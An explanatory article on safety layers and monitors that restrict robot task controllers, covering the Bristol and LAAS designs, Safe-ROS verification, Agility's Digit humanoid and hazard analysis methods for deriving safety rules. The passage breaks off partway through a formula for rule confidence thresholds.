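# Safety layers above robot task controllers, and the case for rules that constrain learned behaviour

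## What a robot safety layer is and where the idea came from

A robot safety layer is a separate part of the control system that can restrict or stop the robot regardless of what the rest of its software commands. Engineers add one when the robot could injure people or damage its surroundings and the software that carries out its tasks is too complicated to trust on its own. The layer is usually simple. It reads sensors, compares the readings with a list of conditions, and limits the motors or cuts their power when a condition requires it.

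A wheeled robot that carries parts across a workshop might have one program that plans the trip and sends the command to drive forward. If a person has just stepped in front of the robot, a second program, running alongside the first, detects the person and blocks the command before it reaches the motors. The robot stays where it is, even if the first program keeps sending the command.

Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, tested something close to this on a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled research robot. Over 20 trials, the safety program restricted the robot's forward motion an average of 218 milliseconds after a person stood in front of it. With the wheels limited to 0.15 metres per second, the robot could travel about 33 millimetres in that time. In another test, they planted a faulty forward command in the task software while the robot stood at a table.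 The safety program suppressed the command, which would have driven the robot into the table.

The outright refusal that the group recorded happened at a table. Their list of 22 rules tells the robot to slow down for a detected person, not to stop. All of this took place in simulation. The group calls the table result expected, because the rule applies whenever the sensors detect a table ahead. Their point was that the robot can stay safe even if the task software has faults.

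### The parts and their names

The program that planned the trip is the task controller, the software that decides what the robot does to get its job done. The program that withheld the command belongs to the safety layer. A hazard is a way the system could cause harm, in this case by running into someone.

A safety rule addresses a hazard by restricting what the robot may do next when its sensor readings or actions meet a set condition. Most rules have the same form as an example in Masson's doctoral thesis from Toulouse, *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019): if the platform goes too fast, then brake. Woodman and colleagues call these rules "safety policies" and describe them as interlocks in software. An interlock is a device that keeps a machine from moving until some condition holds, such as a guard door being closed.

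The rules are based on safety invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as "the robot must not enter a prohibited zone". A moving robot needs time and distance to stop, so a rule that acted only at the moment of violation would act too late. Designers therefore make the rule trigger earlier, at a warning threshold that the robot has to cross before it can break the invariant.

An intervention is the action the layer takes when a rule applies, such as braking, limiting the speed or blocking a single joint. Interventions can be selective. The Bristol design of Woodman and colleagues treats the forward and reverse motions of one drive motor as separate actuators, so a rule can stop the robot from approaching a danger and still let it back away.

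An intervention aims to reach or keep a safe state, a condition in which the robot cannot cause the hazard in question. This is often standstill with the motor power off, but it depends on the hazard, so a designer has to choose a safe state for each one. Masson cites research from 2010 which found that most accidents between people and robots involved the machine crushing someone against an object. A robot that switches itself off at that moment leaves the person pinned. A helicopter in flight cannot shut off its motor and stand still, so one group that Masson describes computed a library of emergency trajectories in advance for the safety system to choose from during the flight.

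The field has no settled name for this kind of component. Masson lists "safety bag", "safety manager", "autonomous safety system", "guardian agent" and "emergency layer", and uses "safety monitor" herself. These components differ in how much they share with the task controller. Some run on their own hardware with a few sensors of their own, while others, including the Bristol one, use the same sensor data as the controller and may inherit its errors.

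### Why a cage was enough for industrial robots

Factories kept people safe from robots for decades with simpler measures. Industrial robots mostly repeat the same movements in a controlled, static place. O'Brien observed in *The Procedural Safety System*, a paper from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, that the safety system in such a setting can be as simple as a shutdown when a person enters the work area, or a cage around it.

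The fence prevents injuries by keeping people out of the robot's reach, which makes most software faults less urgent. A programming error that swings the arm the wrong way may wreck the workpiece or the arm, but it won't hit anyone. The emergency stop covers much of the remaining risk, because someone who sees trouble can press a button and bring a machine on a fixed base to rest. Neither measure depends on what the robot was trying to do, so both could stay the same from one factory to the next.

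This arrangement fails when a robot moves about among people. *LUCIE the Robot Excavator* (Seward, Margrave and colleagues, 1996) lists four ways in which large mobile robots differ from conventional industrial ones: they move, have more power for their weight, need more intelligence to handle loosely defined problems, and carry more sensors directed at their surroundings. Mobility alone makes a fence inadequate, since the danger zone moves with the machine. In the paper's example specification, the excavator works on a building site where a boundary fence keeps out the public, but no barrier separates the machine from the workers.

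The behaviour of such machines is also harder to foresee. Seward and colleagues expected that users would want to train a robot for new tasks, that it would have to rely on rules of thumb, and that it would work in places nobody had arranged for it. In a factory, designers often simplify the surroundings to suit the machine. Woodman and colleagues point out that this is neither practical nor desirable in someone's home, where people close doors, change the lighting, or put a toolbox down where the floor had been clear.

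If the old shutdown triggered whenever a person came near, a robot in a home or a busy workshop would hardly ever move. Masson notes that a monitor that forbade all movement might be safe but would be useless. According to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory where Masson worked, existing monitors for autonomous machines could intervene in only a few ways, such as cutting the power irreversibly. The laboratory wanted temporary interventions that switch on and off with the situation, and a check that the rules leave the robot able to do its job, a property known as permissiveness. A mobile robot, for example, must at least always be able to reach a state in which it is moving.

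A robot that reacts to its situation has to sense that situation correctly, whereas a fence works without sensing. In July 2016 a Knightscope surveillance robot patrolling a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler and caused a minor injury. Masson reports that the child had fallen to the ground and that the robot had not been able to detect him. A year later the same model, patrolling office buildings in Washington, fell down a flight of stairs into a fountain. Neither account describes the robots' safety functions, so the accidents cannot show how well a separate layer works. The first accident shows a kind of failure that no rule of the form "if a person is ahead, then stop" can prevent, because the robot does not detect the person and the rule is never triggered.

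### Why engineers do not simply make the controller safe

A safety layer guards against dangerous commands from the task controller without correcting the faults that cause them. Engineers also try to correct those faults, but the argument for a safety layer is that some always remain. Masson uses a standard division of the ways to make a system dependable: prevent faults through careful design, find and remove them by verification, forecast their consequences through risk analysis, and tolerate the ones that remain. A safety layer belongs to the last group.

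Complex robots are hard to verify. In model checking, a program searches every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach and reports any that violate a requirement. This can establish whether a simple machine meets the requirement. For a complex one, the number of states can grow beyond what a computer can search, and a model simplified enough to search may no longer resemble the robot. The robot's surroundings are even harder to model, because nobody can write a complete model of a street or a kitchen. Tests on the real machine are expensive, may damage it, and cover only the situations that somebody staged. Simulated tests are cheaper, but their results are valid only to the extent that the simulation behaves like the world.

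Seward and colleagues had encountered the same problem in the 1990s when considering regulation. They quote a 1992 report on standards for advanced robots, which found that a robot cannot readily deal with a changing world without a kind of software that is poorly suited to formal proof. Requiring formal methods would in effect forbid the capability. They proposed freeing the working software from that requirement and making a separate safety manager responsible for what the robot may do. They wrote that the working software should still be well engineered, but that the safety manager would have final control and block every action that might create a hazard.

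That division moves the burden of proof to the smaller program, the safety layer, so it is useful only if that layer stays simple enough to check thoroughly. Masson accordingly describes independent monitors as deliberately simple components that have less information about the situation than the controller and fewer ways to respond, and that engineers hold to a high standard of reliability because they are the last barrier when everything else has failed.

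### From an excavator to learned controllers

The oldest name on Masson's list, "safety bag", comes from a 1991 publication. Work since then has covered very different machines, and few of the systems reached regular service.

Seward and colleagues at Lancaster University built LUCIE, a full-size prototype excavator that dug trenches under computer control. Their 1996 paper describes a design for its safety manager but reports no trials of it. *System Architectures and Safety for Mobile Construction Robots* (Seward and Quayle, 1996) describes a successor with automated tracks, the first version that could drive itself.

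By 2004, engineers at the University of Maryland had a working software safety system on Ranger, a robot with long, fast arms for repairing satellites. They had designed Ranger to fly on the Space Shuttle, but by then they were using it as a test bed on the ground and in a water tank.

The Bristol Robotics Laboratory published an architecture with separate safety and task layers in 2010. Two years later, Woodman and colleagues tested a modified version only in simulation.

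*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* (2014), a paper from Toulouse, assumed that software this complex will hardly ever be free of faults. It used a model checker to compute the safety rules that engineers had until then mostly written by hand. The work continued through Masson's 2019 thesis, and LAAS-CNRS lists applications to three industrial partners' robots: a manufacturing robot from Kuka, an airport maintenance robot from Sterela and a livestock-feeding robot from Kuhn. These case studies with industrial robots went further than simulation, but they provide little evidence about daily operation.

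Masson mentions a system outside this line of work, an autonomous tour guide described in a 2003 publication, which ran in public for five months with an independent monitor on its own hardware. The guide also had other safety mechanisms, so it is unclear from the five-month run how much the monitor contributed.

More recently, researchers have applied the idea to learned task controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. Here the layer is often a safety filter, which checks each command and passes, alters or replaces it. These filters have run in simulation and on laboratory robots.

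Learning makes the old problem of the uncheckable controller considerably worse. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give four reasons, writing about the learned software that interprets camera images and other sensor signals:

- Developers train the software on examples and never write down a full specification, so the limits of what it can handle remain unclear.
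- Its inner workings are opaque, and engineers have trouble tracing an output back to its cause.
- The possible inputs vary in so many ways that no test campaign can cover them all.
- A neural network can be wrong with high confidence, which makes its own confidence score a poor alarm.

The first three apply to a learned controller with little change. A team that cannot say what its controller should do in every case, or why it acted as it did, has no complete standard for verifying it. But someone who has never looked inside the controller can still read, debate and test a rule about speed near people.

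Yet the survey also finds that traditional safety layers check the robot's decisions but often rely on the perception software to be right about the scene. In an automatic emergency braking system, for instance, a simple laser reading cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be too cautious to use. Distinguishing them requires a camera and, in practice, a learned model, so the safety layer itself then depends on a component that cannot be fully checked. It is therefore unclear what a small set of fixed rules can guarantee about a robot whose main controller nobody can fully check.

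## How the safety layer overrides the task controller

A safety rule protects people only if the safety layer can enforce it against the task controller. The layer can intervene at several points between a decision and the resulting movement. If it checks early, it can prevent the movement altogether, but it has to predict the action's outcome. A later check can use measurements instead, though the robot may already be moving the wrong way.

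### Four forms of authority

Under a permission scheme, the task controller submits each action to the safety layer for approval. If it plans a trip to a workbench, the safety layer predicts whether the trip could cause harm and approves it only if it finds no hazard. If the safety layer crashes, it approves nothing, so the robot stays where it is. The scheme needs a lot of computing because each prediction requires a model of the robot and its surroundings, and it delays every action until the prediction is finished. It also requires trust in the software that carries out approved actions, since the driving software could take a different route from the one the safety layer checked.

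Under suppression, the controller can send any command, but a gate just before the motors blocks or limits the commands that a rule covers while that rule applies. The safety layer only has to compare current readings with its conditions, and this design requires very little trust in the controller because every command must pass through the gate. Delay is more dangerous here than under a permission scheme, since the robot keeps moving after a hazard appears until the gate closes. A normally open gate may also stay open if the safety layer crashes, unless something else checks that the layer is still running.

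A layer can also ignore commands and monitor only the robot's measured state, cutting motor power when, for instance, the speed exceeds a limit. This method requires the least computing and the least trust, and engineers can add it without access to the controller's software. It also acts the latest, because a bad command must first cause a bad movement. An emergency stop button works the same way, except that a person does the monitoring.

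In the fourth arrangement, two programs or two computers each produce a command and the system carries out the safer one, as with the twin computers of the Ranger satellite-servicing robot. Neither source has to be fully trusted. Running both roughly doubles the computing, and the system has to wait for the slower command before comparing the two. Someone also has to define "safer" in advance, which is easy for two speeds but much harder when one command is to swerve left and the other is to swerve right.

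### The Bristol architecture, step by step

Many designs mix these forms. Woodman and colleagues at Bristol built one with three layers. It monitors the state of the robot and its surroundings, and intervenes by suppressing commands.

The sensor layer turns raw signals into facts, such as "the nearest object is 300 millimetres away", and attaches a number for how reliable each fact is. The other two layers read these facts. The control layer contains the task controller and is the only layer that can start a motor. The safety layer can only limit or block a motor, so a badly written rule can leave the robot stuck or stop it at a bad moment, but cannot make it start moving.

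Each safety rule runs in its own thread, a part of a program that the computer processes alongside others, so a slow rule about people doesn't hold up a fast rule about tables. The Bristol experiments used 22 rules, and so 22 threads. Each thread checks its rule's quick conditions first, such as which mode the robot is in, and leaves the slow sensor checks to the end. As soon as one condition fails, the thread can skip the rest.

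The threads still compete for the processor. Identifying a person took about 44 milliseconds, and the rule needed four samples to confirm the result. With the other rules and the control software running at the same time, the restriction took effect after an average delay of 218 milliseconds. That hardly mattered at the slow test speed, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover about 33 centimetres in that time, before it began to brake. The group warns that the delay could be a problem for faster machines, such as a humanoid with quick arms, and suggests spreading the work over several computers. It also advises against using ordinary rules for certain time-critical checks, such as a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when a program stops responding.

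When a rule applies, it usually restricts only certain movements, although fire detection aborts everything. The rule for standing at a table stops four actuators, and excessive gripper pressure stops one. A rule for a drive motor may block just one direction.

When several rules restrict the same movement, the most severe restriction always applies. If one rule requires the robot to slow down and another requires it to stop, it stops. This resembles the safer-of-two arrangement, applied to restrictions instead of commands. If two rules contradict each other, with one restricting the wheels and the other allowing them to move, the whole robot stops. The designers meant this as a last resort and were working on a tool to find such conflicts beforehand, but at the time it could compare only two rules at once.

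### How the controller finds another way

A robot that did nothing but run into restrictions would get little work done. The Bristol design therefore lets the task controller read which restrictions are active and choose something else to do. The controller consists of separate behaviours, only one of which runs at a time, and a selection program that picks among them. In the group's simplified example, the loop runs like this:

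1. The selection program starts a behaviour that locates an object, turns the robot to face it and drives toward it.
2. The behaviour either finishes or gives up, for instance because a rule has blocked the forward motor.
3. If it gave up, the selection program reads the list of active restrictions, each of which has its own identifier.
4. If the list includes the rule for obstructions, the program starts a behaviour that steers around the obstruction. If it includes the rule for people nearby, the program starts one that negotiates with the person.
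5. The program then tries the original behaviour again.

The safety layer only rules out movements. The controller, which has the information about the task, has to find an alternative. Woodman and colleagues write that a controller that ignored the restrictions would pose no danger but could leave the robot unresponsive, because it would have no way to handle a blocked movement.

The selection program needs the list of restrictions to make its choices, so the control system cannot run with the safety layer switched off. The group therefore could not compare the same robot doing the same task with and without the layer. They report that taking the safety functions out of the control routines made those routines much simpler, but they have no measurements of how much processing this saved.

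### How it differs from Brooks's and the LAAS architectures

The idea of one part of a robot's software suppressing another goes back to the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced in the 1980s. Brooks built robots from simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors, and stacked them in layers to produce more complex behaviour. In the classic example, the bottom layer avoids obstacles, the next wanders and a higher one explores. Higher layers can replace the signals of lower ones.

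That puts the behaviour closest to a safety function at the bottom, where software with more ambitious goals can override it. The Bristol design reverses this order by giving its safety layer priority over the task software, which cannot alter the safety rules. If it could, any change it made would invalidate an earlier proof that the rules were correct.

The LAAS architecture, from the Toulouse laboratory of the same name, is closer to a permission scheme. As Woodman and colleagues describe it, a decisional level plans, a functional level operates the sensors and other modules, and an execution control level sits between them. The execution control level checks whether carrying out a decision could cause a fault and, if so, stops the decision from reaching the functional level.

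The LAAS check therefore comes earlier than the Bristol one and can stop a bad plan before any motor command exists. But a check at that point cannot by itself catch a module that carries out a sound request badly. The Bristol gate sits directly in front of the motors, so it can catch such an error if a rule covers the resulting movement. However, it may let the robot start on a hopeless plan and stop it only partway through.

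### The forward command at 72 seconds

When the Bristol group planted the faulty command at a table, it was using fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error to see whether the safety layer handles it. The simulated robot was sorting parts by collecting each one from a dispenser, judging its quality and carrying it three metres to one of two conveyors. The team chose a forward command because driving forward involves the most hazards, and injected it 72 seconds into the task, while the rule for tables was blocking forward motion.

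The authors call the suppression expected, and their definition of a fault makes it even less surprising, because they count any request for an actuator that a rule is restricting at that moment. Such a fault cannot reveal a missing rule or a table that the sensors failed to detect. The test shows that the gate blocks the request when the controller ignores a restriction, which the design needs, but the authors report only one injection, in simulation.

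The recordings also showed the robot's turning motors switching on constantly, because the controller was set to line the robot up with its target too precisely, so the team loosened the tolerance. Woodman and colleagues also suggest that a controller could learn from its blocked requests and adjust its behaviour over time, though they had not built this.

### Independence and common-cause failure

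The injected command affected only the task controller. Giving the safety layer priority does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the task controller and the safety layer.

If both layers share a sensor, a single fault can make the robot move dangerously and prevent the safety layer from detecting it. Woodman and colleagues give the example of a speed sensor that the controller uses to regulate the robot's speed and the safety layer uses to enforce a limit. Suppose the limit is 250 millimetres per second, the controller's target is 200, and the sensor starts reporting half the true speed. The controller accelerates until the reading reaches 200, when the robot is actually moving at 400. The safety layer receives the same reading, which is below the limit, so it does not intervene.

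The Bristol system partly protects against bad sensors by taking several samples of a reading and lowering its confidence in the result when they vary widely. It treats low confidence as a reason to stop. In simulated tests with an ultrasonic distance sensor, confidence fell sharply after two brief false readings and again when the sensor stopped working. But this check would miss a sensor that steadily reports half the true speed, because its samples would agree with each other.

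The usual answers are redundancy, or having more than one sensor for the same quantity, and diversity, or having sensors or programs that work differently and so are less likely to fail together. A second speed sensor of the same make would help if the first one broke, but perhaps not if both had the same design flaw. The Bristol group was still working out how to combine two sources. The options included using the source with the higher confidence and taking a weighted average, but neither is obviously safe if the faulty source has the higher confidence.

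To find such weak points, the group draws the safety layer as a network running from sensors through rules to motors. In their example, one sensor feeds five of the six rules and, through them, affects every motor. If that sensor failed outright, the system would halt. The drawing shows the designer where a second sensor would be most useful in case the first stops working or gives misleading readings.

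Besides sensors, the two layers may share a processor, an operating system or a battery. Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025), in *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications*, examined four widely used frameworks for high-level robot control. In each, the control logic runs as one process on one computer. Without an extra layer, a hardware fault in that computer could leave the robot unable to reach a safe state in a controlled way.

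### Safe-ROS: a proved rule on a shared robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) shows how much engineers can prove about a safety layer and how much remains outside the proof. It adds a small safety program to a four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot's navigation runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of software for connecting the parts of a robot. Most ROS packages lack formal proof, and the navigation software relies on estimates that are sometimes wrong.

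The prototype's one safety rule is that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects. When the smallest distance falls below the threshold, a Java program adds the fact "too close" to the memory of a software agent. The agent's only plan is to send a stop signal and record that the robot has stopped. The signal goes to a small program between the navigation software and the motors. That program normally passes on every speed command unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces each one with a command for zero speed.

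The Manchester team verified two parts of this chain. They first translated the rule into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula requires that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops. A model checker then checked the possible runs of the agent program and confirmed a version of this property for the agent's "beliefs", the facts stored in its memory. Whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

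The second proof covers the program in front of the motors. The team rewrote the program's core logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it always outputs zero speed while a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands through unchanged.

Both proofs are sound but narrow. The original rule requires an immediate stop, while the proved property allows a stop at any later time, because the model checker cannot handle explicit timing. The agent also records "stopped" after sending the signal, without waiting for a sensor to confirm that the wheels have stopped. With a delay like the one measured at Bristol, a robot moving faster than about 0.23 metres per second would travel the entire 5 centimetres before the stop command took effect.

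In the design as described, the gate lets commands through unless it receives a stop signal, so if the agent crashed or lost its connection, the navigation software would drive the robot unsupervised. The Dafny proof doesn't rule this out, since it only covers what the gate does with the signals it receives.

The team then tested the whole system, first in a simulated nuclear storage room, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. It came too close to walls and objects so often that the team had to adjust the navigation settings, and the safety program still intervened several times. In the laboratory, they placed cones and barrels away from their mapped positions and moved some of them while the robot was driving. The robot stopped in every case. This is better evidence than a test with a planted command, because the navigation software produced the dangerous movements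 itself. But the paper doesn't report the number of trials, the stopping distances or the delays, so it is hard to judge how reliable the system would be in longer use.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover errors in perception, late messages or motors that respond imprecisely. They also have not proved that the safety program and the navigation software together make a safe robot. The underlying operating system is not certified for safety use, and regulators or site operators would still have to accept the verification tools.

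The two parts are also not fully independent. The team wrote them in different programming languages, and the safety agent runs outside ROS, but both parts run on the same computer and use the same laser scan, so neither can detect an obstacle missing from the scan. The team would prefer separate processors and additional sensors, and says the architecture allows for them.

They also acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do everything their current safety program does. They chose software because they want the layer to do more later, such as guiding the robot back to a door along stored waypoints. Stopping the robot may not be enough at a nuclear site, where it could come to rest next to a hazard.

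### Robots that cannot simply stop

Cutting the power is the oldest safety intervention, but it creates a hazard in robots that need power to balance. A wheeled robot stays upright when it stops, whereas a standing humanoid relies on its motors to constantly correct its posture, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone nearby. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

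According to *Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, the third generation of its humanoid robot Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller that communicated with the robot over a link, and the robot fell when the link had problems. Putting the safety controller on separate hardware is consistent with the argument for independence, but here it introduced a new way for the robot to fail.

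The company then added an onboard safety computer that intervenes if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety functions meet performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades for such functions. Digit also gained a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then cuts the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over.

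A controlled stop avoids the sudden collapse, but it makes the safety layer depend more on the controller. Cutting the power works no matter what the software is doing, whereas a controlled stop needs working motors and balance software until it finishes. If the balance software has failed, leaving the power on may not keep the robot upright. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, identifies control methods that can tolerate hardware failures and falls as one of the field's recent trends.

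Agility kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers, like the industrial arms of earlier decades, because it did not consider the onboard computer and the controlled stop sufficient to protect people nearby. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes a robot that detects people with sensors and AI software, then stops or sits down if necessary. Sitting is safer than standing still if the robot then loses power, because it has much less height to fall from.

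*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) also quotes Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, who described a system that chooses its reaction according to the kind of human presence it detects. The robot may move out of the way, stand still or sit. This is far more flexible than cutting the power, but it makes the safety layer depend on AI models to recognise people correctly. Agility says it wants to measure how often such models fail and to keep monitoring them after deployment.

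Digit's record so far provides little evidence of how well this works. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation and nine customer sites, but the earlier models had to stay behind barriers. It also warns that legged humanoids remain less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a greater risk near people.

Schrick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about stopping after operating a delivery robot in public during a research project. They argue that an instant stop in the lower control layers is not enough on a busy street, and that the robot has to assess the situation and choose a series of next steps. They therefore place these reactions in the high-level control software. They still require a "gentle stop", the ability to come to rest safely at any time, above all after a major system failure. These requirements are in tension because choosing a good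 response takes information about the situation that the task controller has, but the robot needs the gentle stop most when the task controller may no longer be working.

Standards for balancing robots are still being developed. Novanta, which takes part in the ISO working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the humanoid standard began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline. On that schedule, the standard would be finished in mid-2028. Agility plans to start expanding in Europe before then, in early 2027.

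## From a list of hazards to written safety rules

The safety layer blocked the planted command at the table only because its designers had foreseen that the robot might drive into a table. It cannot respond to a danger that nobody wrote a rule for. Designers therefore start with a hazard analysis, in which they search systematically for ways the system could cause harm and judge how severe and likely each one is.

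Many teams search for hazards with guide words. The best-known method, HAZOP (short for "hazard and operability"), comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team combines each quantity in a plant with words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "More" applied to temperature means overheating, and "reverse" applied to flow means a product running backwards. For each combination that could happen, the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

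Robot software has functions instead of pipes and flows, so analysing its hazards requires different guide words. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software, to analyse a planned robot waiter. Analysts using SHARD consider what happens if the software omits a function, performs it when it shouldn't, performs it too early or too late, or gives it a wrong value. A range check can catch a "coarse" error, which is a value outside the legal range, but not a "subtle" one, which is legal but incorrect.

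### One function, three guide words

In one version of the Bristol part-sorting task, the robot drives up to a person, stops at a safe distance and takes a part from their hand. A team might analyse the approach like this:

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | The robot approaches faster than intended | It hits the person, or hits them harder | Limit the speed while a person is near |
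| Too late | The robot brakes after the point where it should have | It runs into the person's hands or legs | Block forward motion once the robot barely has room to stop |
| Omitted | The robot never sets off | None; the person waits | None for safety |

The result of an omission depends on which function the robot omits. If it omits the stop instead of the approach, it drives into the person. Dogramadzi's team found the same contrast in the robot waiter. An arm that fails to move at the bar only delays the drink, but a gripper that holds too weakly can drop the drink on the floor. For the gripper, the team proposed pressure sensing separate from the task controller.

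The next step is to decide which hazards need a safety requirement. Woodman and colleagues use a matrix based on the safety standard IEC 61508. It combines a hazard's consequence, from negligible to catastrophic, with its frequency, from incredible to frequent, to give a risk class from I (intolerable) to IV (negligible). Designers must reduce any Class I or II risk to Class III or IV. If they place the fast approach in Class II, the speed limit becomes a safety requirement, and they check whether it lowers the risk enough. If no requirement does, they have to redesign that part of the robot.

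Frequency is the weak point of the matrix. Woodman and colleagues assign the frequency classes by judgement and experience, and say that estimating probabilities gets rapidly harder as the surroundings become more complex. In *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots* (1994), Seward, Bradley and Margrave had earlier suggested comparing a robot excavator with a manually operated one, which avoids guessing at an absolute accident rate. But they noted that adequate data on existing machines is not widely available.

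Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, likewise says that the information needed to rate risk is usually too complex or impossible to obtain. His version of HAZOP puts more effort into the search for hazards. Analysts describe each robot task in a standard diagram notation, list the conditions that must hold before, during and after it, and apply the guide words to every condition. One of his robots helps patients stand up, and one condition of that task is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives the case where a patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall.

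That one task has nine conditions, which combine with six guide words to give 54 possible deviations. For a factory robot in another project, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations and identified 28 hazards. Even so, each of the three projects took less than half a month of one person's work. On the walking robot, the method identified every hazard found by an ordinary preliminary analysis and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Guiochet warns that no single technique finds every hazard, and that his task descriptions leave out conditions such as the level of light.

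### What the guide words missed

Dogramadzi and colleagues had this problem over six sessions in 2011. Their guide words worked well for errors inside the robot waiter, but the discussion kept turning to what the robot might run into. If a motor fault sends it across a room at high speed, it may knock over a chair or injure a child. The guide words did not help the team list things and people like these. The only outside objects that came up were those already in the task description, such as the bar and the drinks.

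The team therefore distinguished mission tasks, such as serving a drink, from non-mission tasks, such as avoiding a wet patch on the floor. The robot needs mission tasks to do its job and non-mission tasks to cope with its surroundings without causing harm. They suspect that non-mission tasks make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do. They also warn that a list of guide words can look so complete that a manufacturer overlooks everything outside it.

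Woodman and colleagues had added a checklist of surroundings and users for this purpose. They wrote it by imagining how a robot the size of the Care-O-bot 3, a research robot for the home, would cope in a factory, a restaurant and a house. It includes rugs that make wheels slip, glass walkways that sensors may miss, open fires, children who climb on the robot and deaf people who can't hear its spoken instructions. They also mention a person whose clothes are wet from the rain, a hazard that none of the systematic methods they investigated would have found.

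The two searches together led to the 22 rules for the part-sorting robot. Asterisks mark the seven that came from the checklist:

| Restriction | Number of rules | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 3 | Fire\*, crash, maintenance mode\* |
| Stop all movement | 5 | Sudden drop\*, spoken "stop", collision with an object, unexpected change in weight\*, unintended movement\* |
| Stop some movements | 9 | Object out of reach, imminent obstruction, table, taking an object from a person, picking up an object, putting one down, orientation of the axes\*, wet floor\*, too much gripper pressure |
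| Slow down | 5 | Approaching a table, person detected, obstruction nearby, carrying an object, approaching an object |

Less than a third of the rules came from the checklist, but these included five of the eight that affect every actuator. Most of the hazards found with the guide words were in the work itself, such as tables, grippers and parts, while the unusual events, such as someone pushing the robot or putting extra weight on it, came from the checklist.

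Its authors accept that it cannot cover everything. Dogramadzi and colleagues later tried to cover what was missing with an "environmental survey", which sorts the robot's surroundings by general properties instead of naming each item. The survey classes objects as points, lines, surfaces or volumes, and anything that moves with a purpose as a machine, an animal or a human. These categories cover every case in principle, but people still have to work out what belongs in each one.

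The trials were small. In one, four people worked for less than two hours and needed the authors' help to complete the form. In another, a student listed the contents of a care home without visiting one. That list did include people lying down and children playing with the robot. If the designers of the shopping-centre robot that hit a fallen toddler had done such a survey, they might have tested for that case.

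### How a requirement becomes a rule

Only some requirements can become safety rules. Padding a robot's arm reduces injuries, but no software condition can replace it. Guiochet also recommends that a human operator approve how the walking-assistance robot helps patients stand, which is a job for staff. *Elicitation of Executable Safety Rules for Critical Autonomous Systems* describes how to use the same kind of analysis to identify the rules that a monitor can enforce while a walking-assistance robot runs.

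A Bristol rule is a list of conditions joined by AND. The first conditions concern the robot's mode, or facts that other rules have recorded, such as the recent presence of a person. The next compare sensor values with limits, and the last sets a minimum confidence in those values. The rule allows the movement if every condition holds and restricts it otherwise. A rule can also do the reverse, restricting a movement when every condition holds.

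Woodman and colleagues took two of their examples from industrial standards. The first, from ISO 10218-1, limits a robot in reduced-speed mode to 250 millimetres per second:

IF the robot is in reduced-speed mode  
AND the end of its arm moves at 250 mm/s or less  
AND confidence is at least 0.6  
THEN allow movement, ELSE restrict it

Taken literally, this rule would also restrict a robot in normal mode, because the first condition would fail. According to the paper, the mode conditions set the context in which a rule is active, so the rule is evidently meant to do nothing in other modes. A programmer who had only the printed rule could easily get this wrong.

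The second example, based on ISO 13855, keeps the robot away from people:

IF the robot is in collaborative mode  
AND the person is at least 100 mm away  
AND robot speed × stopping time + minimum distance < distance to the person  
AND confidence is at least 0.75  
THEN allow movement, ELSE restrict it

Suppose the robot takes half a second to stop and the minimum distance is 100 millimetres. The person must then be more than 175 millimetres away when the robot moves at 150 millimetres per second, and more than 800 millimetres away when it moves at 1,400 millimetres per second, roughly walking pace. The rule includes only the robot's speed, but someone walking towards the robot at that pace would cover another 700 millimetres in the same half second. The standard concerns how fast parts of the human body approach a machine, so the rule leaves out an important part of the standard.

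Few numbers in standards convert this easily into rules. Woodman and colleagues found that the American robot standard of the time had the same speed limit but no other requirement they could turn into a rule. Most standards describe the qualities a finished system should have and leave the numbers to the designer.

An assessor can at least read written rules. *Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (2016) presents a small programming language in which engineers write the safety rules and corrective actions separately from the robot's main program, mainly to make certification easier. In experiments, the rules enforced safe behaviour in existing robot software.

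### How sure the robot has to be

The minimum confidence in a Bristol rule comes from the hazard analysis. The designers give each hazard a severity *s* and three risk weights, for people (*r*ₕ), movable objects (*r*ₘ) and fixed objects (*r*_f). They use only the largest weight:

confidence needed to allow movement = *s* × max(*r*ₕ, *r*ₘ, *r*_f)

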